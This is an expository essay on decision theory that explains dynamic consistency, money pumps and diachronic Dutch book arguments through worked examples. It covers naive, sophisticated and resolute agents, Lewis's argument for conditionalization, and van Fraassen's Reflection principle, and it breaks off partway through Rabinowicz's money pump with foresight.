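# Dynamic consistency and dynamic Dutch books: when agents that revise their plans can be exploited

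## Plans, revisions and what counts as exploitation

An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later stage of a plan, it still wants to do what it planned, unless it has learned something the plan made no provision for. Philosophers and economists both study this property as part of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each choice looks right at the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls any such case a dynamic choice problem. Since the 1950s, decision theorists have used such cases to argue that if an agent's plans do not hold, someone who makes the right offers at the right times can take its money and give nothing in return. They disagree about which agents are vulnerable to this and what it would prove about them.

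### A translator halfway through a novel

A translator holds a contract for the first ten chapters of a twenty-chapter novel. Before she begins, a broker offers to swap it for a contract covering the whole book, for $50. He adds that when she has finished chapter ten, he will offer to swap her back to the short contract for another $50. She knows about both offers from the start.

Decision theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, with squares for the agent's choices and circles for chance events. The translator's tree has two squares and no circles. At the first square, before chapter one, she can refuse the swap, which ends in the short job with no fees. If she accepts, she reaches the second square, after chapter ten. There she can carry on, which ends in the long job at a cost of $50, or swap back, which ends in the short job at a cost of $100.

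Suppose that at the outset the long job is worth $200 more to her than the short one. After the $50 fee for swapping, it is still worth $150 more. If she swaps to the long job and then back, she ends up with the short job and $100 less than if she had never swapped. Suppose also that halfway through, tired of the book, she would value stopping at $200 more than carrying on, and so would gladly pay the second $50.

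A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice point it may reach. The translator can plan to refuse, to accept and carry on, or to accept and swap back. Before chapter one, accepting and carrying on looks best to her. After chapter ten she no longer wants to carry on, so she is dynamically inconsistent. If she does what she wants at each choice point, she ends up with her original contract and $100 less.

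The tree has the same shape as one the economist Peter Hammond used in 1976, which *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) describes. Hammond's chooser is considering trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and likes addiction least. But once he has started, the addiction reverses his ranking of stopping and continuing. The broker's fees only make the harm easier to measure.

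### When a change of mind is harmless

In this version, the translator's tastes stay fixed, but she learns something partway through. There is a one-in-five chance that the second half of the novel is in a dialect she finds very hard, and she will know only when she gets there. The decision tree now has a circle, for this chance event, between the two squares that mark her choices. If the prose is standard, the long job is worth $200 more to her than the short one, as before. If it is in dialect, the long job is worth $200 less. Her best plan is to accept the first swap and swap back only if the second half is in dialect. This plan is worth 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $100 = $100 more on average than refusing the first swap. Carrying on regardless is worth only 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $250 = $70 more.

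If the dialect turns up, she pays to swap back. She has not dropped her plan, because it included a clause for dialect, or should have. A friend who had only heard her say "I'm doing the whole book" might think she had.

No exploiter can live off revisions of this kind, and the reason is short. Take an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the highest total. Let its values stay put, and let it revise its probabilities by conditionalization: on learning exactly E, it sets its new probability for H to its old probability of H given E. The total for a plan is a sum over the branches of the tree, so the plan with the highest total also prescribes the best choice on each branch the agent might reach. The agent therefore still wants to follow it on arrival. Now suppose that some other plan, such as refusing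 every offer, would have left the agent better off however chance turned out. That plan would have had a higher total, and the agent would have chosen it at the start. Hey and Lotito treat the general result as well known: for an agent with expected-utility preferences, dynamic inconsistency does not arise. (Why an agent should revise by conditionalization at all is a separate question, with a Dutch book proof of its own.)

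The tired translator, by contrast, learns nothing new in the first ten chapters. She already knew how long the book was and how she gets with long books, but her ranking has changed. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a person free to reconsider a spending plan would keep to it even if everything he had expected about his desires and his means came true. He answered that the person generally would not, and that someone who abandons an earlier plan need not have acquired surprising new tastes or any new knowledge. Shefrin (2025) describes two common forms of this problem. People repeatedly put off a task until tomorrow, and they decide in advance which risks they will accept but then change their minds as events unfold. Beliefs can also change without new information, as when someone's confidence that it will rain on Friday falls overnight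 although they have seen no forecast.

Corrected mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose the translator valued the long job so highly only because she had multiplied pages by hours wrongly, and she redoes the sum after chapter ten. She has learned nothing new about the world, since she had every figure on the first day, yet it would be perverse to ask her to stand by the bad arithmetic. She still loses $100, and a broker who had multiplied correctly at the start could have predicted the loss. The fault lies in her first evaluation, and correcting it limits the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses a related difficulty. An agent that is unsure of a logical truth is exposed to a certain loss, although intermediate confidence may be the most reasonable attitude for someone who has not found the proof. So exposure to loss does not by itself show that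 an agent with limited reasoning power is irrational. It may also be hard for an observer to tell a corrected sum from a change of taste, because neither follows from new information.

### Pumps and books

A sure loss is an outcome that, however chance turns out, is worse than another the agent could have had by choosing differently. The translator who ends up with the short job and $100 in fees has a sure loss, because they could have had the same job without paying any fees. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together leave it with a sure loss. The broker's two swaps are a small money pump. The most discussed money pumps work on agents with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A all at once, and these pumps require no change of mind.

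A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair or better by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee the agent a loss. It is the betting counterpart of a money pump, which uses trades. In a standard bet, the agent pays a price and receives a stake if some proposition is true. The bet is fair by the agent's probabilities if the price equals the stake times the probability the agent gives the proposition. Suppose an agent gives rain on Friday a probability of 0.6 and also gives a dry Friday 0.6. It will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. These two bets form a Dutch book, because the agent spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

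The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example by showing that someone can construct such a set of bets against any probabilities that break the axioms of probability. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no such set exists against probabilities that obey the axioms, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. Without the converse, the theorem would not show that breaking the axioms is a fault, since agents who obey them might be exploitable too.

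In a dynamic (or diachronic) Dutch book, the exploiter offers the bets at different times, and the agent's probabilities may be coherent on each day. Suppose that on Monday the agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain on Friday and 0.4 to a dry Friday. By Tuesday it has swapped the two probabilities without learning anything, and both parties knew on Monday that it would. The agent buys a bet on Monday for $0.60 that pays $1 if it rains on Friday, sells it back on Tuesday for $0.40, and has lost $0.20 before Friday.

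### What an exploiter may not do

Writers call the party who makes the offers a bookie, an arbitrageur or a trader, among other names; "exploiter" here covers them all. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson sets out conditions that most of the debate needs in some form. The agent must know the whole set-up in advance, and the exploiter must not rely on any knowledge that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

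The dialect version of the story shows why. A broker who has read the second half can collect $100 from a translator with stable preferences by hiding what it contains or lying about it. These tricks work on consistent and inconsistent agents alike, so losing to them is no evidence of whether the victim's preferences are consistent. Losing through bad luck isn't evidence either. A translator who knowingly takes the gamble and runs into dialect loses $100, but she would have gained $150 if there had been no dialect, and she could sensibly take the same gamble again.

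The agent must also be free to refuse. In Gustafsson's version, at least one plan open to the agent must amount to refusing every offer, and the agent is irrational in knowingly paying for what they could have kept for free. Losing money to a robber doesn't show irrationality, because the victim has no such plan.

Exploitation should be judged against what the agent would have had by walking away, because an agent can pass up something better without being defective. Gustafsson gives a case that shows this. An exploiter makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's winnings, and the agent may stop whenever it likes. If it never stops, it must hand everything back and pay a little extra. Wherever it does stop, it would have had more by stopping one offer later. Even an agent whose only relevant preference is for more money over less must therefore forgo a sure gain whatever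 it does, so forgoing one cannot be the mark of a defect, though handing over money for nothing still can be. For the same reason, Gustafsson sets aside schemes in which the exploiter might have to part with something the agent prefers to its original holding, since these begin to look like ordinary trade.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How much the broker collects depends on what the translator does about her own inconsistency.

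If she is naive, she chooses the plan that looks best now and wrongly assumes that she will carry it out. She accepts the first swap intending to finish the book, then pays to get out after chapter ten. Strotz used "spendthrift" for someone who, like her, does not recognize that he will depart from his plans. Hey and Lotito use "myopic" as another word for naive, but Gustafsson distinguishes the two. In his terms, a myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, while a naive agent compares whole plans. The broker exploits both, but only the naive agent will take a step that is unattractive on its own in order to reach something good later.

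A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. It uses backward induction, solving the tree from the last choices to the first and taking the later choices as settled at each step. The translator will pay to swap back at the second square, so she can replace that square with "short job, $100 in fees". At the first square she is then choosing between the short job with those fees and without them, and she sends the broker away. Strotz named this strategy consistent planning, the search for the best plan among those one will actually follow. It keeps her money safe, but she gives up the long job, which she would have valued $150 higher. Strotz also described precommitment, which could get her the long job. She could sign away the right to swap back, if someone will let her. An arrangement that removes a later option or makes it costly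 is called a commitment.

A resolute agent needs no such arrangement, because it carries out the plan it adopted even when its preferences at the later choice point, taken alone, favour something else. The resolute translator accepts the first swap, would rather stop when she reaches chapter ten, and finishes the book anyway. By her original ranking, she does best of the three. Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In a late chapter, *Connections*, he presents it as the answer to the specific problem facing an agent whose way of evaluating options does not fit expected utility. Resolute choice conflicts with separability, an assumption behind backward induction that what an agent should choose at a given point depends only on what it can still reach from there. Whether anyone can rationally act against a present preference in this way is contested.

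Only the naive translator pays the broker and gets nothing in return. In this tree, then, an agent can be exploited only if it is dynamically inconsistent and fails to foresee that it will change its plan, although some agents that do look ahead can be exploited in more cleverly designed trees. People seem to come in all three types. In an experiment with 50 students, Hey and Lotito found that most were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. Hey reports another experiment in which the majority were classified as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive or myopic, so the proportions may depend a good deal on the task and the method of classification.

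### A danger or a symptom

There are two ways to understand the claim that an agent is exploitable. The practical reading treats it as a warning that the agent is liable to lose money. The entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the obvious replies. The agent may never meet a clever bookie, or may decline to bet. The bookie might also take the other side of the bets. If the agent that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to a dry Friday sells the two bets instead of buying them, it collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a certain gain of $0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek has built a mirror-image argument on this symmetry. The warning has force only where there are exploiters who can work out which way to trade.

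On the symptomatic reading, the loss is only a sign of a fault that the agent has whether or not an exploiter exists. Our weather bettor values a certain dollar at $1.20 when it comes as a pair of bets, but at $1 when it comes as a dollar. Ramsey and de Finetti, who founded this line of argument, both regarded such probabilities as a kind of inconsistency. Gustafsson likewise thinks the likelihood of meeting a money pump is irrelevant, because an agent's rationality should not depend on the situation it happens to be in.

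The symptomatic reading fits the weather bettor better than the translator. He holds both of his prices at once, whereas she ranks the long job first before chapter one and the short job first after chapter ten, and neither ranking contradicts itself. Gustafsson's pumps avoid this difficulty because he keeps the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in a person at odds with himself over time, so long as he takes the conflict into account, and even described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals". If he is right, the translator's $100 loss shows only that she failed to predict how her ranking would change. Those who think a single agent's preferences should show some agreement from one month to the next will take the same loss as evidence against the rankings themselves.

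## Revising beliefs and the dynamic Dutch book

The bettor who swapped its probabilities for rain overnight lost $0.20 because it changed its beliefs without learning anything. An agent that changes its beliefs only in response to evidence can lose money in much the same way if it changes them by the wrong amount. The philosopher David Lewis came up with the argument for this. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis, whose own version did not appear until 1999. The argument's defenders take it to show that an agent should revise its beliefs only by conditionalization.

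### Lewis's three trades

Let E be the proposition that the barometer falls overnight, and H the proposition that it rains on Friday. The agent's credence in E, the probability it gives to E, is 0.5. Its credence in H given E is 0.6, so a conditionalizer would move to 0.6 in H after learning E. This agent plans to move to 0.4 instead, and the exploiter knows it.

Today the exploiter sells the agent a bet on rain for $0.60. If the barometer falls, the bet pays $1 if it rains on Friday and nothing if it doesn't. If the barometer does not fall, the bet is called off and the exploiter returns the $0.60. He also sells the agent a side bet for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if the barometer falls. Both prices are fair by the agent's credences. Tomorrow, if the barometer has fallen, he offers to buy back the bet on rain for $0.40, which is by then the agent's fair price, and the agent accepts.

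| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought today | −$0.60 | $0 (price returned) |
| Same bet, sold tomorrow | +$0.40 | no sale |
| Side bet, after its price | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Friday's weather makes no difference, because by then the agent holds no bet on it. Buying at $0.60 and selling at $0.40 costs the agent $0.20 if the barometer falls and nothing otherwise. The side bet spreads that loss evenly over the two cases, so the agent is certain to lose money.

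In the general case, p is the agent's credence in H given E, q is the credence in H it plans to adopt on learning E, and d is the gap p − q. The side bet pays d if E is true and costs d × P(E). If E is true, the agent's total is −p + q + d − d × P(E), and the first three terms cancel. If E is false, it loses only the price of the side bet. Either way it loses d × P(E), here 0.2 × 0.5. When q is higher than p, the exploiter reverses the two trades in the bet on H, buying it today at p and selling it back tomorrow at q. He still sells the agent the side bet, with d now equal to q − p, and the agent again loses d × P(E). Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, adds that the exploiter can pay a small premium on each trade, so that the agent prefers making it to declining it, and still profit.

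If the agent conditionalizes, d is zero and the exploiter wins nothing from this book. Skyrms proved in 1987 that no other book works either. Suppose a conditionalizer learns E on the second day and then buys a bet on H for $0.60. It could have had the same payoffs by buying the bet on the first day for the same price, with a refund if E is false. So whatever an exploiter can win by trading on both days, he can win by trading on the first day alone. But nobody can make a one-day Dutch book against probabilities that obey the axioms.

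Lewis assumed that the agent never misreads its evidence. Suppose instead that the agent and the exploiter both become certain that the barometer fell when it did not. The agent then sells a bet on rain for $0.40, and if Friday is dry it finishes $0.30 ahead. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes a repair in which the exploiter makes tomorrow's trade conditional on E as well, and offers it regardless of what the two of them have come to believe. An agent that is sure E is false will accept, since it expects the exploiter to cancel the trade. The agent now loses $0.10 in every case, even when both have misread the barometer, and conditionalization is still the only safe rule.

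### What the exploiter has to know in advance

Anyone whose beliefs change would lose money to someone who knew beforehand how they would change. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) describes an agent whose credence that a cricket match will be cancelled is 0.5 in the morning. Dark clouds gather, and by lunchtime its credence is 0.75. An exploiter who foresaw this could buy a bet on cancellation from the agent for £0.50 at breakfast and sell it back for £0.75 at lunch, leaving the agent £0.25 down whether or not the match went ahead. The agent has reasoned perfectly well; it loses because the exploiter had information about the clouds, or something equally useful.

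Lewis's exploiter has no such advantage. Like the agent, he knows the agent's present credences and its updating rule (which credences it would adopt in response to each thing it might learn), but not which of these things it will learn. Skyrms stresses that the theorem applies to the present credences and the rule together, and that philosophers who look only at the agent's credences on two dates tend to find the argument unconvincing. Because the exploiter can count on the agent's disposition to follow its rule, the agent loses $0.10 in the barometer case even on a night when the barometer holds steady and the agent's credence in rain never goes wrong.

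An agent with no updating rule escapes this particular Dutch book. Suppose nobody, including the agent, can tell how it would react to a falling barometer. The exploiter can still sell it the conditional bet for $0.60, but its credence in rain may then jump to 0.8, and he would have to pay $0.80 to buy the bet back, so he risks a loss. Skyrms says that Lewis's proof does not show that an agent must have an updating rule. (An agent without one may still lose on average if its beliefs swing too widely, but that is not a sure loss.) This protection is odd because it depends on the agent being unpredictable even to itself, and it disappears if the agent has opinions about what it will later believe.

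### Trusting one's later self

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about such opinions, which he called Reflection. On the supposition that its later credence in H will be r, an agent's present credence in H should also be r:

P(H | later credence in H is r) = r

An agent that obeys Reflection treats its later self as an expert. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a dynamic Dutch book, which Mahtani illustrates with a woman called Delia. At the start of an evening out, Delia's credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. She thinks there is a 0.2 probability that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and her credence will have irrationally risen to 0.9. Her current credence conditional on this happening is still 0.7, which violates Reflection.

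The exploiter uses Lewis's trades with "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9" in place of E. Early in the evening, Delia sells him a bet on kebabs for £0.70, on condition that her credence rises to 0.9. If it does, she buys the bet back at ten for £0.90. She also buys a side bet for £0.04 that pays £0.20 if her credence rises. She loses £0.04 whether or not it rises. The exploiter has to find out Delia's credence at ten, but he doesn't need to know any rule in advance.

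Yet Delia seems right to discount what she will think when drunk. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) gives the similar example of a driver who is certain that nobody can drive safely after ten drinks, and also certain that after ten drinks he would feel sure he could. If he knows that he will have ten drinks tonight, perhaps because someone will force him to, then Reflection requires him to be sure now, while sober, that he will be safe to drive.

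Maher also describes a drug that makes whoever takes it certain how a coin will land, and is equally likely to make them certain of heads or of tails. A bookie pays $1 for a correct call and takes $2 for a wrong one. Someone who obeys Reflection must expect to win the bet they would make under the drug, and so should take the drug. But betting under the drug amounts to guessing, at an average loss of $0.50. William Talbott gave a more ordinary example. People expect to forget what they had for dinner, but nobody thinks they should therefore be less sure of tonight's dinner.

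Van Fraassen answered that a credence is a kind of commitment. He thought that someone who will not stand behind their own future credences lacks integrity, as does someone who says "if I promised to marry you, I still might not do it." Maher finds the comparison faulty. He thinks the driver is more like someone who says that a decision to marry would be foolish, which people can say with their integrity intact, than someone who expects to break a commitment.

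So the same kind of argument supports both conditionalization, which most philosophers accept, and Reflection, which most reject. Either dynamic Dutch book arguments prove very little, or there is a relevant difference between Lewis's argument for conditionalization and van Fraassen's for Reflection.

### Seeing the loss coming

Maher takes the first view. The barometer agent knows its own plan, so it can look ahead like the sophisticated translator. It sees that if it buys today's bets, it will sell tomorrow at $0.40 and finish $0.10 down, so it declines them, even though they are fair taken alone. Maher compares this to refusing an even bet because the tax office will take a share of any winnings. If the agent is unsure whether the second offer will come, it may reasonably accept today's bets, but then the loss is no longer certain.

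Skyrms replies that Maher wrongly assumes the exploiter will leave if the agent declines today. Suppose the agent declines, the barometer falls, and the exploiter returns to buy a bet on rain for $0.40. The agent's credence is then 0.4, so it sells. Today the agent considers that a bad sale, because it values the bet at $0.60 given a falling barometer. It expects to lose $0.20 if the barometer falls, which has probability 0.5, so its expected loss is $0.10. Declining today is therefore worth the same as accepting. Once the exploiter adds a small premium to each trade, accepting is worth more, because it involves more trades. The agent then prefers to accept, even though it foresees a sure loss. The exploiter also has a reason to return. If he started with the same credences and conditionalizes, he values the bet at $0.60 after the barometer falls and is glad to pay $0.40.

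The agent could still keep all its money by refusing on both days, so the case meets Gustafsson's condition that some available plan amounts to refusing everything. A resolute agent might carry out that plan, but the sophisticated agent cannot, because it knows it will accept tomorrow.

Skyrms aims his reply at Lewis's book, but it also works on the drinker. In Maher's version, the driver gives a probability of 0.5 to having the ten drinks. The exploiter first offers a bet that loses him 1 unit if he stays sober. If he drinks, it wins him 2 if he cannot drive safely and loses him 2 if he can. Once he is drunk, the exploiter offers a second bet, which wins him 1 if he can drive safely and loses him 3 if he cannot. If he accepts both offers, he loses 1 in every case. If he refuses the first bet and the exploiter still offers the second, he will accept it once drunk. While sober, he calculates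 his expected loss from this as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so he does better to accept the first bet and lose 1 for certain.

Paying is a sensible way for the driver to limit the damage. Nothing is wrong with his sober opinions, and he pays because he cannot stop his drunken self from betting. Skyrms's reply therefore brings back the sure loss, but it does not show that the agent is irrational when it accepts that loss. Skyrms himself agrees with Maher that rationality does not require avoiding dynamic Dutch books at any cost.

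### Two dates or two people

In 1991 David Christensen asked why it is a fault for one person's credences to differ from one date to another. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) recounts how he compared such a person to a married couple who share a bank account and disagree about the weather. Suppose the husband's credence in rain is 0.6 and the wife's is 0.4. An exploiter sells him a $1 bet on rain for $0.60 and buys the same bet from her for $0.40, so the account loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Nobody concludes that either spouse is irrational. The same trades made with the husband at two different times, if his credence fell from 0.6 to 0.4, would be a dynamic Dutch book. Christensen inferred that such books place no constraint on ideally rational agents. Miller notes that this left Christensen, who accepted conditionalization, without the leading argument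 for it.

Miller resists the conclusion. He compares both kinds of disagreement, and static incoherence, to a fault in a computer system whose processors report conflicting values and cannot reliably settle on one. Since the same uncorrected faults cause all three, he sees no principled reason to count only one-day Dutch books against an agent.

How well the comparison holds depends on how much unity one expects of a person over time, a question that also divided readers of the tired translator case. Unlike the spouses, who don't set each other's credences, the barometer agent has a rule for its own future credences and disagrees with that rule before any evidence comes in. It thinks today that 0.6 is the right response to a falling barometer, but it plans to respond with 0.4. Delia has no such plan, but fears that something will happen to her.

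### Self-doubt and incoherence

R. A. Briggs tried in 2009 to turn this difference into a test. On Briggs's account, a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if its bets lose money in every possible situation, including those where the agent has different credences and would have refused the bets. If Delia stays sober, she makes only the two early bets. In a situation where her credence did rise to 0.9 and kebabs are unhealthy, those two bets would gain her £0.16 on the side bet and let her keep the £0.70, so they do not lose everywhere. Briggs would therefore diagnose self-doubt, which a coherent agent may have. The test does not excuse Lewis's book in this way, because it considers only situations in which the agent's evidence is true. If the agent saw the barometer fall, for example, the test excludes situations in which it did not fall.

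Mahtani attacks Briggs's test in an earlier paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose you are eating spaghetti tonight, but you suspect that you will later forget this and have only your habits to go by. You eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you ate it tonight would be 0.1. By Briggs's test this is mere self-doubt. Now suppose also that someone will offer you a bet on tonight's dinner, and that your reaction will show you what your credence is. Your later credence is then part of your evidence, so the test excludes situations where it is different, and you lose van Fraassen's bets in every situation that remains. The test therefore implies that you are incoherent just because you will know your own credence a little better, which cannot be right.

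Briggs accepted the consequence in correspondence with Mahtani, holding that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Mahtani's example shows how demanding this requirement is. A spectator at a chess match hears from a master that one player can force mate in two. The spectator works quickly through the moves and correctly decides which player it is, but is not quite certain that she has reasoned well. She is hardly incoherent for having this doubt, though she may have been a little careless.

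Mahtani's 2015 paper proposes instead that a book reveals incoherence only if the agent loses under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words in the bets. Lewis's book meets this condition, but van Fraassen's does not, because it depends on the meaning of the word "credence". Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not uninterpreted sentences. This seems a serious difficulty, since nobody can say what a bet would pay until its terms have a meaning.

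Rescorla instead questions van Fraassen's assumption that the exploiter can read the agent's later credence without error. If Delia's credence has risen to 0.9 and the exploiter mistakenly thinks it has not, he never makes the ten o'clock offer, and she may keep her winnings from the early bets. Agents can be wrong about their own credences too. Rescorla shows that once such mistakes count among the possible outcomes, an agent that obeys the axioms and conditionalizes on whatever it becomes certain of faces no sure loss, even if it violates Reflection. On this account, van Fraassen's argument for Reflection fails while Lewis's argument for conditionalization can still succeed, but this difference depends on people being fallible about what they believe.

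### Agents unsure of their own credences

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) examines that fallibility. An agent has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. It knows that it will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, and that its credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. Its expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than its current credence of 0.5, so it violates Reflection.

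Such an agent's uncertainty after tails is puzzling, because it should be able to reason, "I am not certain of heads, so it was tails." Zollman and Dorst describe two agents that fail to do so. One knows its own credence but now thinks it may have failed to notice the coin landing heads, a possibility it had earlier ruled out. The other has not changed its view of what is possible, but does not know that its credence is 0.5.

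An exploiter who can see the agent's posted prices beats both. He buys a $1 ticket on heads from the agent today for $0.50. If tomorrow's price is $1, he keeps the ticket and collects $1. If tomorrow's price is $0.50, the coin must have landed tails, and he sells the agent two worthless heads tickets for $0.50 each. The agent loses $0.50 either way. If the agent posts no prices, the exploiter can offer a small trial bet and infer the agent's credence from whether it accepts.

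The agent that is unsure of its own credence can defend itself here. When it is about to post $0.50, it can notice the figure, realize that the coin landed tails, and change the price. But it then obeys Reflection from that moment on, so its violation lasts only until it acts. The agent that has readmitted a lost possibility lacks this defence, because it learns nothing from observing its own prices.

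The two differ if the exploiter must fix all his offers in advance and cannot react to anything the agent does. He can still exploit the agent that readmits the possibility of unnoticed heads. Today he offers the agent a bet that wins $2 on tails, loses $1 on noticed heads, and loses $100 on unnoticed heads, which the agent is certain will not happen. Tomorrow he offers a bet that wins $7 on unnoticed heads, loses $3 on tails, and pays nothing on noticed heads. The agent takes both bets and loses $1 whether the coin has landed tails or noticed heads.

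No fixed set of offers guarantees a loss for the agent that is merely unsure of its credence. It expects to make any choice it faces tomorrow at least as well as it would today, because by then it will either have learned the truth or be no worse informed. It could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news of heads, but by its own estimate that would leave it worse off.

Whether the unsure agent counts as exploitable therefore depends on how freely the exploiter may react to it, and Zollman and Dorst leave this open. They suspect the answer depends on how reliably an agent acts on its credences. If there is random noise between credence and action, an agent cannot infer its credence from its own behaviour, and its violations of Reflection can persist. But with enough noise, even a flagrantly incoherent agent will sometimes refuse a bet it should take, and the ordinary idea of a sure loss no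 longer applies.

### Changing beliefs in the middle of a task

Lewis's argument applies most strongly to an agent that meets foreseeable kinds of evidence and reacts to them in a settled way. If the agent regularly under-reacts or over-reacts, anyone who knows its habits can take money from it. The loss may be tiny. If the agent's new probability differs by 0.05 from the one conditionalization gives, and the evidence turns up one time in a hundred, the agent loses a twentieth of a cent for each dollar at stake, though the exploiter can raise the stakes or repeat the trades.

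Agents often change their minds during a task without new evidence, sometimes just by thinking more. In Maher's example, someone ponders the square root of 289 and comes to believe that it is 17. A rule that allowed agents to change their credences only by conditionalizing on new evidence would forbid this, which is absurd. Maher suggests that an agent regards a change of belief as learning just when the change satisfies Reflection, that is, when the agent would trust beforehand whatever credence it was going to reach in that way. The translator's change of belief when she redoes her sum after chapter ten satisfies Reflection, since she would have said on the first day that a careful recalculation deserved more trust than a hasty one. The driver's change of belief after ten drinks does not, since the driver would not have trusted it beforehand.

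Used like this, Reflection helps an agent decide which changes of mind to bring about. Maher proves that, other things being equal, a change that violates Reflection is never better, by the agent's present lights, than one that satisfies it. When other things are not equal, a change that violates Reflection can still be the better choice. Suppose you think a friend is 90 percent likely to know how the coin in the bookie's game will land, but you know that after talking to him you would be completely certain he was right. You should still talk to him, even though you will end up overconfident, because the bet you then make is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, whereas you get nothing if you stay away. Huttegger, in *In Defense of Reflection*, is more hopeful about the principle itself and argues that dynamic Dutch books do support it if read undogmatically.

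Forgetting is the hardest case to reconcile with conditionalization. An agent that strictly conditionalizes stays certain of anything it was once certain of, so anyone who forgets what they had for dinner has broken the rule. Mahtani considers an amended rule that covers only agents that have gained evidence and lost none. An agent that drops information partway through a task would then not be at fault, but it could still be exploited. Suppose it is certain today that it is eating spaghetti, and both it and the exploiter know that its credence will have fallen to 0.1 by next year. The exploiter can sell it a bet that pays $1 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti for $1, then buy the bet back next year for $0.10.

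## Cyclic preferences and agents that look ahead

Unlike the forgetful diner, an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money without changing its mind. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955, crediting Norman Dalkey, and Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the extra $500 doesn't make up for the lower prestige. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more, which is enough for her to give up the prestige.

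People can naturally come to have cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, traces many cycles to the habit of comparing options two at a time and in several respects. In one of his examples, people cross a lawn to save time. A single extra crossing never does visible damage, so one more always looks better than one fewer. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, which is worse than not crossing it at all.

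### The standard pump and its assumptions

The candidate holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C. If she accepts, he offers to swap C for B, and if she accepts that too, he offers to swap B for A at a price of $20. The series ends as soon as she refuses. She prefers what he offers each time, so she accepts all three swaps and finishes with her original contract and $20 less. (In the original story the dean charges for every swap, but one fee is enough.)

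The argument needs more than the three preferences:

- She prefers A to B by enough to pay a small fee for it. Otherwise she could keep her money by never paying for anything.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout. Critics object that she is free to revise them, but Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up the cycle to keep her money, the argument has succeeded.
- Her choices obey separability, which a resolute agent would reject.
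- An outcome counts as the same however she arrives at it. If "A less $20, when I could have kept A for free" were a separate outcome, she might like it less than B and refuse the last swap. Gustafsson answers that one could excuse any series of choices in this way, and he allows only distinctions that an agent may rationally care about.
- She knows the whole series in advance, just as the dean does.
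- Knowingly paying for what she could have kept for free would show that her preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation.
- She chooses myopically.

Someone who knows the whole series has no reason to judge each swap in isolation, but comparing whole plans in the naive way may not help her. Each of the four possible outcomes (A, B, C, and A less $20) is worse than some other, so she cannot pick one that nothing beats. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This excludes A less $20 but allows her to aim for B. She then makes two swaps to get B. When the dean makes his last offer, A without the fee is no longer available, so she pays $20 for A.

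### Seeing the series coming

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees what the dean is planning can reject his offer and stop the pump. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote. In the simplest version, the candidate notices that the swaps lead back to A, $20 poorer, and refuses the first swap.

Backward induction gives a slightly different answer. At the last offer, she would choose A less $20 over B. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A less $20, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, and presumably to A less $20, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A, and she takes C. She makes one swap and pays nothing. Starting to trade would not cost her $20, because she would stop in time, but Schick was right that foresight protects her.

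More rounds would not help the dean. As Rabinowicz points out, an agent that uses backward induction knows where accepting the first offer will lead. It accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has, so it cannot end up with its original holding less a fee.

### An exploiter who keeps coming back

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on such an agent. The exploiter, a dean, is persistent, like the bookie in Skyrms's reply to Maher. The pump has three stages, and if the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next stage. The table shows the reasoning at each of her seven possible choice points, from last to first.

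| Her answers so far | She holds | He offers | Outcome if she accepts | Outcome if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | B | A for $20 | A less $20 | B |
| Yes, no | C | B | B | C |
| No, yes | C | B | B | C |
| No, no | A | C | C | A |
| Yes | C | B | A less $20 | B |
| No | A | C | B | C |
| None yet | A | C | A less $20 | B |

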